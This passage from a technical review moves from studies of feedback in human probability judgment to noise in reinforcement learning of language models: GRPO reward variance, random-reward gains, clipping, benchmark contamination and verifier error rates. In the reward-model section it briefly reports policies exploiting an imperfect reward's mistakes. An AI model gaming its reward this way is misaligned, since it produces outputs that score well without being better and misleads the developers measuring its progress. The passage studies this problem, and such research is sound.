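In a more realistic test, Wigton, Patil and Hoellerich taught medical students to diagnose urinary tract infections from simulated cases. Students who saw the weights they gave each sign beside the correct weights learned faster than students who learned only whether each patient had an infection. Holzworth notes that in the group's 1984 report, students given only outcomes partly corrected the weights of the most important signs but changed the others little. This result is expected if single outcomes contain too little information to correct many weights at once.

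Tape, Kripal and Wigton got a different result in 1992. They had 60 medical students estimate the risk of death from heart disease using five risk factors, each present or absent. Some students saw the correct weights beside their own, some saw the correct probability for each simulated patient, some saw both and some saw neither. The correct probabilities greatly improved the students' calibration and their ability to distinguish patients at higher and lower risk. The weights alone did not improve any measure.

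Tape and colleagues suggest that showing people the correct weights helps more when they do not know how to combine the cues or when the cues have complicated effects. Here the risk factors were simple and the students already weighted them consistently. They may instead have needed to know how common death was overall, which a list of weights does not show. Feedback that gives the correct probability also differs greatly from ordinary outcome feedback, because chance does not affect it. A student who says 30% and learns that the right answer was 15% knows exactly how far off she was, but she would learn very little from hearing that the patient survived.

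The benefits can carry over to real patients. In another 1992 experiment, Poses and colleagues compared two groups of seven experienced physicians, using their judgments about 885 patients. Both groups attended a lecture, and one also received computerized cognitive feedback and regular reports on how common the disease was. That group's diagnostic judgments improved more than the other's. However, the experiment included few physicians, and it cannot separate the effect of the computerized feedback from that of the reports.

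In many jobs, people's decisions also change the situation they face next. A manager who hires more programmers this month has a different team to manage next month. *Alternative Conceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Environments* (1993) describes an experiment in which people managed simulated software projects. Those who received cognitive feedback did best, followed by those who received feedforward, which usually means guidance given before the task. Those who received outcome feedback did poorly. Information during a project may help a manager more than instructions at the start because the relevant facts keep changing, but the experiment's ranking alone does not establish this.

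### Better knowledge but more overconfidence

Task information can improve one part of a probability judgment while making another part worse. The Brier score, averaged over many forecasts, has three components:

Brier score = variability + calibration error − discrimination

Variability depends only on how common the event is. Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the event occurs in the cases given that probability. Discrimination measures how far those frequencies are from the overall frequency, so it is high when forecasts separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

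Suppose half of all patients recover, and a doctor can learn to divide them into two equal groups, one with an 80% recovery rate and the other with a 20% rate.

| Forecasts | Variability | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% for everyone | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 100% for one group, 0% for the other | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 80% for one group, 20% for the other | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |

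A doctor who learns which signs predict recovery may move from the first row to the second, becoming better at distinguishing patients who will recover from those who won't, but also overconfident. To reach the third row, she has to learn that her confident forecasts are wrong a fifth of the time.

Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, found that improving calibration and improving discrimination require different feedback. They trained people to make probability judgments about art history, giving some environmental feedback (information about the subject) and others performance feedback (information about how accurate their judgments were in general). Environmental feedback improved discrimination but increased overconfidence, while performance feedback reduced overconfidence but did not improve discrimination.

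Earlier experiments had similar results, but they tested each kind of feedback on a different task. Stone and Opel describe one from 1980 in which Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave people 11 sessions of 200 general knowledge questions and discussed their accuracy with them after each session. Calibration improved, mostly after the first session. When Benson and Önkal had people forecast football games in 1992, feedback about calibration made the forecasters better calibrated but no better at telling likely winners from likely losers. Feedback about their discrimination scores did not improve their forecasts, presumably because people learn nothing about football from a low score.

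Performance feedback is close to what Balzer and colleagues call functional validity information, which added nothing to task information in the baseball experiments. This may be partly because the researchers measured achievement, which is a correlation. A correlation stays the same if someone moves all her judgments further from their average by the same proportion, so it cannot detect this kind of overconfidence. People who must state probabilities, rather than rank cases correctly, need to learn about their own errors as well as about the task.

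### Tasks that nobody has described

Task information has to come from someone who already knows how the task works. In the laboratory this is the experimenter, but a doctor facing a new disease has no such source and can learn which cues matter only from outcomes. Holzworth describes 1988 experiments by Klayman in which 36 students learned to predict the behavior of a computer display that depended on four to six cues, several of which nobody had pointed out. The students discovered hidden cues from outcome feedback, more effectively when they could design their own tests.

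Outcomes are also needed when the task changes. In 1965, Peterson, Hammond and Summers had 29 nurses make 200 predictions from three cues with weights of 2/3, 1/3 and 0. After 100 trials, the weights became 0, 1/3 and 2/3, while the cues themselves stayed the same. The nurses had put the original weights in the right order within 20 trials, but they needed more than 40 to order the new ones correctly. A list of the original weights would have saved them the first 20 trials, but it would have misled them in the second half unless they kept paying attention to the outcomes.

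## Reward variance and unstable training

Plain GRPO changes the policy in response to every difference in reward within a group, including differences due to luck. Unlike a person who knows how noisy a task is, it has no mechanism for ignoring a surprising outcome.

### Signal and noise in one group

Suppose a model recommends treatment A in half of its responses and treatment B in the other half. A works 60% of the time and B 50%, and each response earns 1 if a simulated patient recovers and 0 if not. The variance of these rewards has two parts:

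reward variance = variance between the average rewards of different responses + average variance within a response

The first part is signal, because it reflects real differences between the treatments, and the second is noise, the randomness that remains once the response is fixed. The two average rewards are each 0.05 from the overall average of 0.55, so the signal is 0.05², or 0.0025. The noise is the average of 0.6 × 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.245, so only about 1% of the reward variance is signal.

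Suppose the same model solves a math problem half the time, and a reliable checker scores its answers. The reward variance is 0.25, almost the same as before, but all of it is signal. Both tasks produce groups with similar proportions of ones and zeros, so the rewards in a group do not show which kind of task produced them.

If a group contains four responses of each kind, treatment A has more successes 48% of the time, B has more 26% of the time, and they tie 26% of the time. About one group in four therefore pushes the model toward B, the worse treatment. Reducing that share to 5% would require about 120 responses of each kind per group.

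*Drowning in Routine* (2026) defines the signal-to-noise ratio of an update as the size of its expected value divided by its standard deviation. In the treatment example, the difference in success rates averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.35, giving a ratio of 0.29. According to *Learning to Present* (2026), a paper on training a model to make slides, learning becomes unreliable when this ratio falls below 1. That is true of a single group, but the ratio grows with the square root of the number of groups, reaching 2.9 over 100 groups. B would then come out ahead overall only about once in 500 times.

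This calculation assumes that the policy stays the same while evidence accumulates, but training changes it after every step. If early luck leads the model to recommend B 90% of the time, 43% of groups of eight will contain no recommendation of A and so provide no evidence that A is better. The effects of this luck can therefore take a long time to undo.

### Noise in film recommendations

In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a real training signal was noise. They trained models to answer requests for film recommendations on Reddit, where an average of 5.3 people had replied to each request. The existing method, Rank-GRPO, picks one of these people for each training example and rewards the model for each title in its list that this person also named. Because 88% of the titles were named by only one person, a good list can score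 well or badly depending on whom the method picks.

The choice of person accounted for 85% of the variance in the advantages. The program compared all eight lists in a group with the same person's reply, so subtracting the group average removed any luck that affected the lists equally. The remaining noise came from luck that favored some lists over others. In 55% of the comparisons, all eight lists received the same score, so the model learned nothing from them.

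Li and colleagues then rewarded a title if anyone who replied had named it, and the share of comparisons without a signal fell to 12%. Across ten combinations of model and dataset, the new method matched the old one's 2,000-step performance in 25–53% as many steps. When they continued training until neither method improved, the new one was never significantly worse but often only slightly better, so noise mainly slowed training in this case.

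Pooling the replies also changed the training objective, because a title that one person named now counted as much as one that everybody named. A separate test kept the original objective and averaged the advantages over everyone who replied. This still improved results by 0.93 percentage points, which is better evidence that removing noise helped.

### How division magnifies luck

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which gives a lone success among eight responses an advantage of about +2.65. This makes sense if the model has found a rare correct solution. But suppose every response has a 5% chance of success, whatever it contains. Then about 28% of groups will have exactly one success, and training on them will make the model more likely to repeat the wording and reasoning of a response that was only lucky.

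Bay and Yearick show that GRPO's update from a group is the average direction that favors the successes minus the average direction that favors the failures, multiplied by the standard deviation of the rewards. If GRPO didn't divide by the standard deviation, the multiplier would be the variance.

| Successes out of eight | Advantage of each success in GRPO | Size without division | Size with division |
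|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| 2 | +1.73 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| 4 | +1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

A group with one success still has a smaller update than an evenly split group, but dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards narrows the gap, even though the group with one success provides worse evidence. Its average direction for successes comes from a single response. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) gives this as the reason GRPO's updates are noisy when successes are rare.

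Averaging each reward over many outcomes reduces noise, but the division can undo some of the benefit. Li and colleagues also tried rewarding each title by the share of people who named it. If one list in a group contains a title that one of 40 people named, and the other lists contain nothing that anyone named, the rewards barely differ. After the division, that title gets the same advantage as one that all 40 people named.

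In one such run, training of Llama-3.2-3B became unstable after about 850 steps. The KL divergence, which measures how far a model's probabilities have moved from those of a reference model, rose from 0.6 to 47. Li and colleagues describe the problem as a worst case rather than a typical one, because a different model trained normally with the same reward once they controlled the length of its lists.

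### Larger groups and smaller steps

More responses per prompt give a better estimate of which ones are good. But if a developer can afford only a fixed number of responses per step, larger groups leave room for fewer prompts. Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, derive the best compromise for a version of GRPO without the division. With *G* responses per prompt and *N* responses in total, the average squared error of the update is

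error = (*c*₁ × *G* + *c*₂ + *c*₃ / (*G* − 1)) / *N*

Here *c*₁ measures how much the ideal update differs between prompts. The other two constants measure variation between responses to the same prompt, and *c*₃ grows with the reward variance. The first term rises with group size and the last one falls, so the error is lowest at

best *G* = 1 + √(*c*₃ / *c*₁)

Gong and colleagues derive this result for rewards that depend only on the prompt and response, but it also suggests using larger groups when rewards depend partly on chance. Pure noise leaves *c*₁ unchanged, because it does not affect the ideal update, but it increases *c*₃. If *c*₃ is 49 times *c*₁, the best group size is 8. If noise makes *c*₃ four times as large, the best size rises to 15.

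In Gong and colleagues' experiments on mathematics and code, the best size varied between datasets and during training. Models did better when the program estimated the size during training than when it stayed fixed. They also warn that large errors can make updates unstable and, in severe cases, cause the policy to collapse.

Other results on group size are mixed. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026), larger groups improved language models up to a point, but training took longer and eventually ran out of memory. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) tested GRPO on classical reinforcement learning tasks and found that groups of eight generally did better than larger ones. Both results are consistent with the formula, in which the best group size depends on the task.

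Smaller steps reduce noise by spreading the same movement over more samples. If a developer halves the step size and doubles the number of steps, training requires twice as many responses. The systematic part of the movement stays about the same, but the standard deviation of the random part falls by about 30%.

### Limits on how far the policy can move

Clipping is another common safeguard that limits the damage noise can do. A model generates text in small pieces called tokens. Developers often generate a batch of responses and then use it for several updates to the model. Once these updates have raised a token's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%, clipping stops the batch from raising it further. A similar limit applies to decreases.

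The other safeguard is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, usually based on the KL divergence. It pulls the policy back when a series of lucky rewards has moved it, but it also resists changes that good evidence supports. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* points out that clipping and the penalty can weaken noisy updates without making them more accurate.

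In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained R1-Distill-Llama-8B without clipping, using rewards assigned by coin flip. This Llama model had already learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Its accuracy on a mathematics test rose from 65.6% to 76.6% in the first 100 steps. At around step 150, the updates became extremely large and accuracy dropped sharply.

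Clipping can also affect the variety of a model's responses. Researchers measure this variety by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many responses and low when it concentrates it on a few. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open mathematics model, with coin-flip rewards. Its entropy fell steadily with clipping and rose without it.

Even without clipping, random rewards can make a policy less varied. For a policy with two options, Chen and colleagues prove that small random updates lower entropy on average when the less likely option has a probability above about 18%, and raise it when the probability is below that level. A large loss of entropy, known as entropy collapse, can stop learning because a model that keeps giving the same response has nothing to compare it with. But in these experiments, accuracy sometimes improved as entropy fell and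 sometimes got worse.

### When rewards vary too little

A group of responses with identical rewards leaves the model unchanged. If the model solves a problem 50% of the time, fewer than 1% of groups of eight responses have identical rewards. The share rises to 43% if the model succeeds 90% of the time, and to 92% at 99%. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups to avoid using computation on them. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) shows that the update is largest when half the responses succeed, which supports generating more responses to prompts of medium difficulty.

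Selecting prompts by reward variance alone is risky when outcomes are partly random. A model predicting a fair coin flip succeeds half the time, so its rewards have the largest possible variance, but there is nothing to learn. A program that selects prompts this way would favor coin flips over many problems the model could learn to solve.

Noise also keeps training from settling. Once a model has mastered a mathematics problem, most groups have identical rewards and the updates nearly stop. But if a model always recommends the best treatment, and that treatment works 70% of the time, only 6% of its groups of eight will have identical rewards. Updates from the other 94% will keep changing how the model words and justifies the recommendation, although neither affects the outcome.

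Even rewards that aren't identical can vary too little for a policy to learn much from them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examines reward models, which learn from human preferences how to score responses. Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, meaning how often it ranks two responses correctly. But a model that scores three responses 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499 can rank them perfectly and still barely push the policy toward the best one.

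Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to

(reward variance)^(−1/3)

A thousandfold drop in variance therefore makes the minimum time ten times as long. Their reward models always give the same response the same score, so all of this variance comes from differences between responses. Adding random numbers to the scores would increase the total variance but not speed up learning.

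In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained the language model Pythia-2.8B with several sources of reward. A high-quality reward model stood in for true human preferences. Five others were trained on its rankings of different mixtures of Pythia's own responses and responses from other models. Another kept the high-quality model's rankings but moved the scores closer together. The researchers put all the scores on a common scale before comparing their variances. The table shows four of these sources.

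| Source of reward | Reward variance | Accuracy on Pythia's responses |
|---|---|---|
| Trained only on Pythia's responses | 0.630 | 66% |
| Trained only on other models' responses | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| True reward with scores squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% |

The squeezed reward was perfectly accurate, but it improved the language model much more slowly than less accurate rewards did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the imperfect reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training, progress under an imperfect reward stopped sooner and could reverse, because the language model began to exploit the reward's mistakes.

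After one pass, the increase in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues designed to be accurate but slow, so the correlation with accuracy may not be negative for other reward models. In a second experiment, which used publicly available reward models, the one with the highest variance was inaccurate and did not produce the best results by the true reward.

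GRPO's division should help when scores are squeezed into a narrow range, because it enlarges small differences within each group. But it enlarges real differences and differences due to luck equally, so it is most useful when a small difference in reward reliably indicates a better response.

### Training on rewards assigned at random

If rewards are independent of the responses, all of their variance is noise. Every response is equally likely to get a given positive advantage, so the updates should cancel out on average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rate or Fate?* that the policy drifts when the reward cannot distinguish good responses from bad ones.

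By contrast, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards improved a model's accuracy. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO, giving each response a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, regardless of its answer. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points from 49.4%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

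Rewarding a random 70%, 30% or even 0.1% of responses, instead of half, also led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. Rewarding no responses had no effect. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the gain largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a competition whose questions were newer than the model. There, random rewards and the other weak or incorrect rewards that Shao and colleagues tried changed accuracy by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

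### Clipping that strengthens existing habits

Shao and colleagues argue that clipping prevents the random updates from canceling out. Suppose the clipping limits are 20% above and below a token's starting probability. A token that starts at 85% cannot reach the upper limit, which is above 100%. It can fall past the lower limit, and clipping then blocks further decreases but still allows increases, so random rewards tend to push common tokens back up. A token that starts at 1% reaches the upper limit at 1.2%, after which clipping allows only decreases. Over many updates, this could strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

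One such habit of Qwen2.5-Math-7B was writing Python code as part of its reasoning, although it could not run the code. It did so in 65% of its answers before training. Those answers were right 61% of the time, compared with 28% for the others. Random rewards eventually raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Making the model begin every answer by saying it would use Python raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, so more frequent use of code could plausibly explain much of the gain from random rewards.

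Shao and colleagues also disabled clipping in three different ways. Over about 650 steps, none of these methods produced the same increase in code or a reliable gain in accuracy. However, results varied greatly with the random seed, and some runs improved anyway. In the original 2025 paper, they left the exact mechanism to future work. In a 2026 revision, they give clipping as the explanation and say that such gains do not reflect a genuine improvement in ability.

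### Test problems in the training data

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the MATH-500 test problems. When they showed it the first 60% of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any problem exactly. This is strong evidence that MATH-500 problems were in Qwen's original training data.

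Wu and colleagues then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorized. Rewards for accurate answers steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems, while random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain. This result doesn't rule out clipping as the cause of gains from random rewards on other problems. Wu and colleagues suggest that clipping raises the already high probabilities of memorized answers, but doesn't do the same for tokens in the answers to long arithmetic problems, which have probabilities closer to 50%.

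*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks for memorization inside the model and reports layers that appear to trigger recall of stored answers. But for some tests, it assumes the model had memorized any question it got wrong before training and right afterward. These tests can show how recall might work, but they are weak evidence that recall caused the gains.

Some of the apparent gain may also come from a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat format, which marks the user's message and the model's reply, greatly reduced the untrained model's accuracy. Much of the later improvement only brought it back to the level it could reach without this format. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post to the original paper, reports that adding an irrelevant passage to the prompt raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 19.4 points without any training. Chandak, Goel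 and Prabhu criticize starting scores in reinforcement learning research more broadly, including those in the random-reward experiments.

### Stronger models that withstand the noise

Chen and colleagues reject clipping as the source of the gains and argue that contamination cannot be the whole explanation. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They calculate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is limited evidence against clipping, because with random rewards the unclipped part averages out to zero, while a much smaller correction that always pushes in the same direction can still matter after many updates.

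The experiments by Chen and colleagues are a more serious challenge because they show the opposite of what Shao and colleagues found. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Chen and colleagues also report gains for R1-Distill-Llama-8B and QwQ-32B, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain as much. They conclude that random rewards help a model when it is already strong on the problems in question.

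To explain this, they calculate how much credit random rewards take away from correct responses. With *k* correct responses out of *G*, the average loss is

*k* × (*G* − *k*) / *G*

In a group of 16 responses, the average loss is 4 when 8 are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Stronger models therefore lose less, and their results should fluctuate less. But the average loss equals all the credit that correct responses would have received from accurate rewards. On average, random rewards push the model neither toward correct responses nor away from them, so this calculation can explain why strong models are more stable but not why they improve.

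The additional models do not rule out contamination either. Chen and colleagues say that MATH-500 contamination appears in both the Llama model underlying R1-Distill-Llama-8B and the teacher model used for its distillation, and QwQ-32B comes from the same developer as Qwen2.5-Math. The weak results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B suggest that contamination alone is not enough to produce strong results, since that model may also have been trained on the test problems.

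### What remains contested

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping settings and models. Chen and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently help and sometimes did harm. The main unresolved conflict is over clipping, which one group found necessary for reliable gains and another did not. An experiment that varied only clipping, used many random seeds and tested the models on new problems would help resolve it.

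The explanations are partly compatible. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are correct, so any reliable improvement must come from the training algorithm, from what the model already knew, or from a starting score that understated its ability. The evidence for the last two is strong, but the role of clipping in the training algorithm is less certain. Researchers who test a noisy reward on Qwen2.5-Math-7B therefore need a comparison run with random rewards, because a gain of 20 points on MATH-500 does not by itself show that the model learned anything from the reward.

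## Training against a verifier that makes random errors

A typical verifier accepts most right answers and rejects most wrong ones, unlike a reward assigned by coin flip. If the verifier's mistakes are random, we can predict with a short calculation how much they slow training and at what point training starts to make the model worse.

### How errors shrink the reward gap

Suppose a verifier accepts wrong answers at rate *f* (false positives) and rejects right ones at rate *m* (false negatives), regardless of the question or anything else about the response. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − *m*, and a wrong one earns *f*. The gap between them is

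*J* = (1 − *m*) − *f* = 1 − *f* − *m*

Statisticians call this number Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for a coin flip, and negative for a verifier that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. If *f* is 0.1 and *m* is 0.2, right answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so *J* is 0.7. (All of this assumes that each answer is definitely right or wrong, unlike a forecast of a random outcome.)

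The same factor scales the advantages. If the model is right with probability *a*, its average reward is *f* + *J* × *a*. Subtracting this average leaves an average advantage of *J* × (1 − *a*) for right answers and −*J* × *a* for wrong ones. With a perfect verifier, these would be 1 − *a* and −*a*. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group mean, so random errors multiply its average update by *J* without changing the update's direction. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

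GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the verifier's errors change. The table shows the average update as a fraction of the update from a perfect verifier, for *f* = 0.1 and *m* = 0.2.

| Responses that are right | Dr. GRPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.17 |

When a model solves a problem almost every time, a perfect verifier's rewards hardly vary, and GRPO enlarges the update by dividing by their small standard deviation. Random verifier errors make the rewards vary more, which removes most of this enlargement.

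### Learning, drift and unlearning

Rad and colleagues use this result to model a whole training run. They group a model's possible responses to a prompt into a few recurring lines of reasoning and track *p*, the total probability of the wrong ones. In the simplest version, with one right and one wrong option, GRPO changes *p* like this:

rate of change of *p* = −*η* × (*J* / *σ*) × [*p*(1 − *p*)]²

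Here *η* is the step size and *σ* is the standard deviation of the rewards. The formula combines three facts.

1. The average advantage of right answers exceeds that of wrong answers by *J* / *σ*.
2. Training needs both kinds of answer to compare, so the push on the policy is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*).
3. A push of a given size moves a probability most when it is near one half, which contributes *p*(1 − *p*) a second time.

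Everything in the formula except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines the direction of training. If *J* is positive, wrong answers become steadily rarer. If *J* is zero, the policy doesn't change on average and only drifts because of random sampling. If *J* is negative, training undoes the model's earlier learning, and wrong answers become more common until they dominate.

When several lines of reasoning are correct and *J* is positive, the one that was most probable at the start gradually displaces the others. Random errors slow this process but do not change which one becomes dominant. A model can therefore lose variety even when its verifier is perfect.

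### When noise changes only the speed

Rad and colleagues find that as long as *J* is positive, training with a noisy verifier eventually reaches the same accuracy as training with a perfect one, and the noise only slows it down. They estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps.

In their model, training takes exactly 1/*J* times as long when updates omit the division, as in Dr. GRPO. In GRPO, the slowdown grows as the model improves. With *f* at 0.1 and *m* at 0.2, their formula implies that, starting from 50% accuracy, GRPO takes 1.7 times as long to reach 90% as it would with a perfect verifier, and 3.3 times as long to reach 99%. Without the division, both would take 1.4 times as long. A developer who stops at a fixed number of steps may therefore see lower final accuracy even if the theory is correct.

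The theory also depends on several assumptions:

- The errors are random, and *J* stays positive throughout training.
- The model already gives a right answer some of the time. If it never does, there is nothing to reinforce.
- Each step is small, and the model generates fresh responses for it.
- There is no penalty for moving away from the starting model.

The last assumption often fails, because many developers use a KL penalty. The policy then stops improving when the penalty balances the push from the reward, which happens sooner when the push is weaker. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that a model trained this way still ends up better than it started if *J* is positive, but strictly worse than with a perfect verifier.

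How much the verifier's errors lower the final accuracy depends on the strength of the penalty. For a model that starts at 30% accuracy, with *f* at 0.1 and *m* at 0.2, the paper's formula gives a final accuracy of about 64% when the penalty weight is 1, compared with nearly 100% for a perfect verifier. When the weight is 0.01, the final accuracy is above 99.9% with either verifier.

### Tests on code generation

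Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They checked each program with unit tests and then flipped some of the verdicts at random. They ran each condition five times for 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

| *J* | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
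|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The model improved when *J* was positive, barely changed when it was zero and got much worse when it was negative. This is good evidence for the predicted boundary, but Rad and colleagues say their runs were too short to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up with the clean one.

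The unlearning was also much faster than the formula predicts. From the same starting point, a *J* of −0.1 should move the model less than a third as fast as a *J* of 0.3. But the model lost 12.6 points at −0.1, and gained only 3.2 and 1.8 points in the two conditions at 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that the failing model may have written longer responses. The training software gave zero reward to any response over the length limit, so *J* would have fallen further as training went on.

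In the two conditions with a *J* of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how quickly the last wrong answers disappear late in training, but that part of their theory predicts the opposite order. The division by *σ*, the standard deviation of the rewards, explains the difference better. At 12.8% accuracy, *σ* is about 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives, so the average update is 2.3 times as large with only false negatives.

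Most responses to a hard problem are wrong, so false positives have more opportunities to occur. By the same formula, the order would reverse on problems that the model solves more than half the time. Rad and colleagues' warning that false positives are especially dangerous may therefore apply mainly to hard problems, at least when the errors are random.

*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests whether more computation can make up for a noisy verifier, by training two small Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and varying the number of responses per prompt. The accuracy gap between models trained on noisy and clean rewards persisted despite substantial increases in computation. This counts against the claim by Rad and colleagues that either more responses or more steps would help. But their formula has no term for the number of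 responses, and sampling more of them makes the average update more accurate but doesn't make it larger. Longer training would test the formula more directly.

### Mathematics with 40% of rewards flipped

A much-cited experiment seems to show that noise hardly matters. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems. They reversed the rewards on a random share of the problems, so all four responses to an affected problem got the wrong reward.

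Flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions makes *f* and *m* both 0.4, so *J* is only 0.2. The model still improved from about 5% on MATH-500 to a best score of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without flips. When Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for half the questions, making *J* zero, training failed.

The failure at 50% fits the theory, but the small loss at 40% is less informative than it looks. In the same paper, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "first, I need to", without checking its answers. Its score still peaked at 70.21% before falling as its responses became too long to finish. Most of the gain on this test evidently did not require rewarding correct answers. The starting score of 5% may also have understated the model's ability, since an answer counted only if it appeared in the required format. Comparing each run's best score also favors noisy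 runs, whose scores may fluctuate more.

Other models tolerated far less noise. With rewards flipped on 30% of questions, Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500, although a *J* of 0.4 should only slow learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to the model's weaker reasoning.

*Mirage or Method?* (2025) suggests that the effect of uninformative rewards depends on how well a model already suits the task. These rewards did not help Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics or either Llama or Qwen2.5-7B on difficult logic problems, but both models improved on some easier tasks. This explains why some models gain more than others, but not why one would fall to zero. The formula describes only the average update, and when right answers are rare, the random part of each update may do harm that the formula leaves out.

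The harm from verifier errors also depends on whether they affect single responses or whole groups. In a 2026 experiment by Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, described by Gupta and Joshi, flipping 10% of individual responses lowered performance by 3.0 to 4.7 points. Flipping up to 15% of whole groups lowered it by less than 2 points, even though *J* was lower for the group flips. This contradicts Lv and colleagues' expectation that flipping single responses would do little harm.

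The way GRPO calculates advantages may explain this. If all eight responses to a problem are correct, flipping every reward in the group leaves the rewards equal to each other, so the update is still zero. If each reward is instead flipped independently with a 10% chance, 57% of such groups will have mixed rewards. When only one response in a group is marked wrong, it gets an advantage of −2.65 even though it is correct.

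### Larger losses in a second set of experiments

El Mansouri and colleagues found that random errors could greatly harm training. They trained five small models with Dr. GRPO and flipped the rewards of individual responses. The table shows final accuracy at two of the noise levels they tried.

| Model | Test | Perfect verifier | *J* = 0.7 | *J* = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
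| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

Across all noise levels, the losses ranged from 0.2 points to 30.7. The largest occurred when Llama-3.2-1B trained with a *J* of only 0.1.

Gupta and Joshi argue that these losses need not contradict Rad and colleagues, because El Mansouri and colleagues trained for a fixed period, with a KL penalty and without clipping. The fixed period is a plausible cause, since training stopped after ten passes through the data and a model that learned more slowly may not have reached its final accuracy by then.

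The penalty is a less convincing explanation. By El Mansouri and colleagues' own formula, its weight of 0.01 should lower the eventual accuracy negligibly, even when *J* is 0.1. However, the formula assumes that the model fully solves the optimization problem at every step, which does not happen in real training.

In a separate 50-step test, ordinary PPO clipping raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy under noise by 5.7 to 6.8 points, while very tight clipping lowered it. The test did not include a perfect verifier, so clipping might have helped just as much without noise.

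The choice of model mattered most, but not in the way Lv and colleagues' results suggest. At a *J* of 0.3, Qwen3-4B lost 27 points, while Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing. Some of this difference may be chance, because each condition had only one run, and Llama-3.2-3B scored higher with more noise than with less. Training each model several times, until accuracy stopped rising, would show how much of the damage is permanent.

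### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows *f* and *m* can undo their effect on the average reward:

corrected reward = (reward − *f*) / *J*

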